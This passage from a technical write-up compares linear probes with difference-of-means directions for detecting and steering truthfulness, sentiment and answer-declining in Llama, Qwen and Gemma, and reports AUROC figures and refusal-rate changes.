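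Suppose true and false answers differ by 1 on average in each of two independent coordinates, with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. The difference of means is (1, 1). The best probe is (1, 1/9), which gives the second coordinate less weight because it is noisier. If the scores are normally distributed, the probe has an AUROC of 77%, compared with 67% for the difference of means. But if the model's output depends on the second coordinate, a push of length 1 along the probe moves that coordinate by only 0.11, compared with 0.71 along the difference of means.

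Something similar happened in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. But steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means, in all six combinations of model and concept and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so no direction could steer better simply by disturbing the model more.

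Steering with a probe loses more of the effect for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, although an intermediate direction was stronger than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

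They also steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions, using a direction that mainly separated questions the model declined to answer from questions it answered correctly. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated the same wrong answer in at most two of five samples, and confident if it did so in at least four. These are the changes in how often the models declined to answer, in percentage points:

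| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

For this concept, the best probe steered almost as well as the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma, so the two roles don't always require clearly different directions.

The large gap between uncertain and confident errors supports Zur and colleagues' idea that a model is easier to steer before it has settled on an answer, although the comparison here is across questions instead of tokens. A stronger push in a random direction also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones, so part of this difference doesn't depend on the "unknown" direction. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even on questions the model had answered correctly in at least one of five samples.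 It corrected 11% of those errors in Llama and 3% in the other two models, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction.
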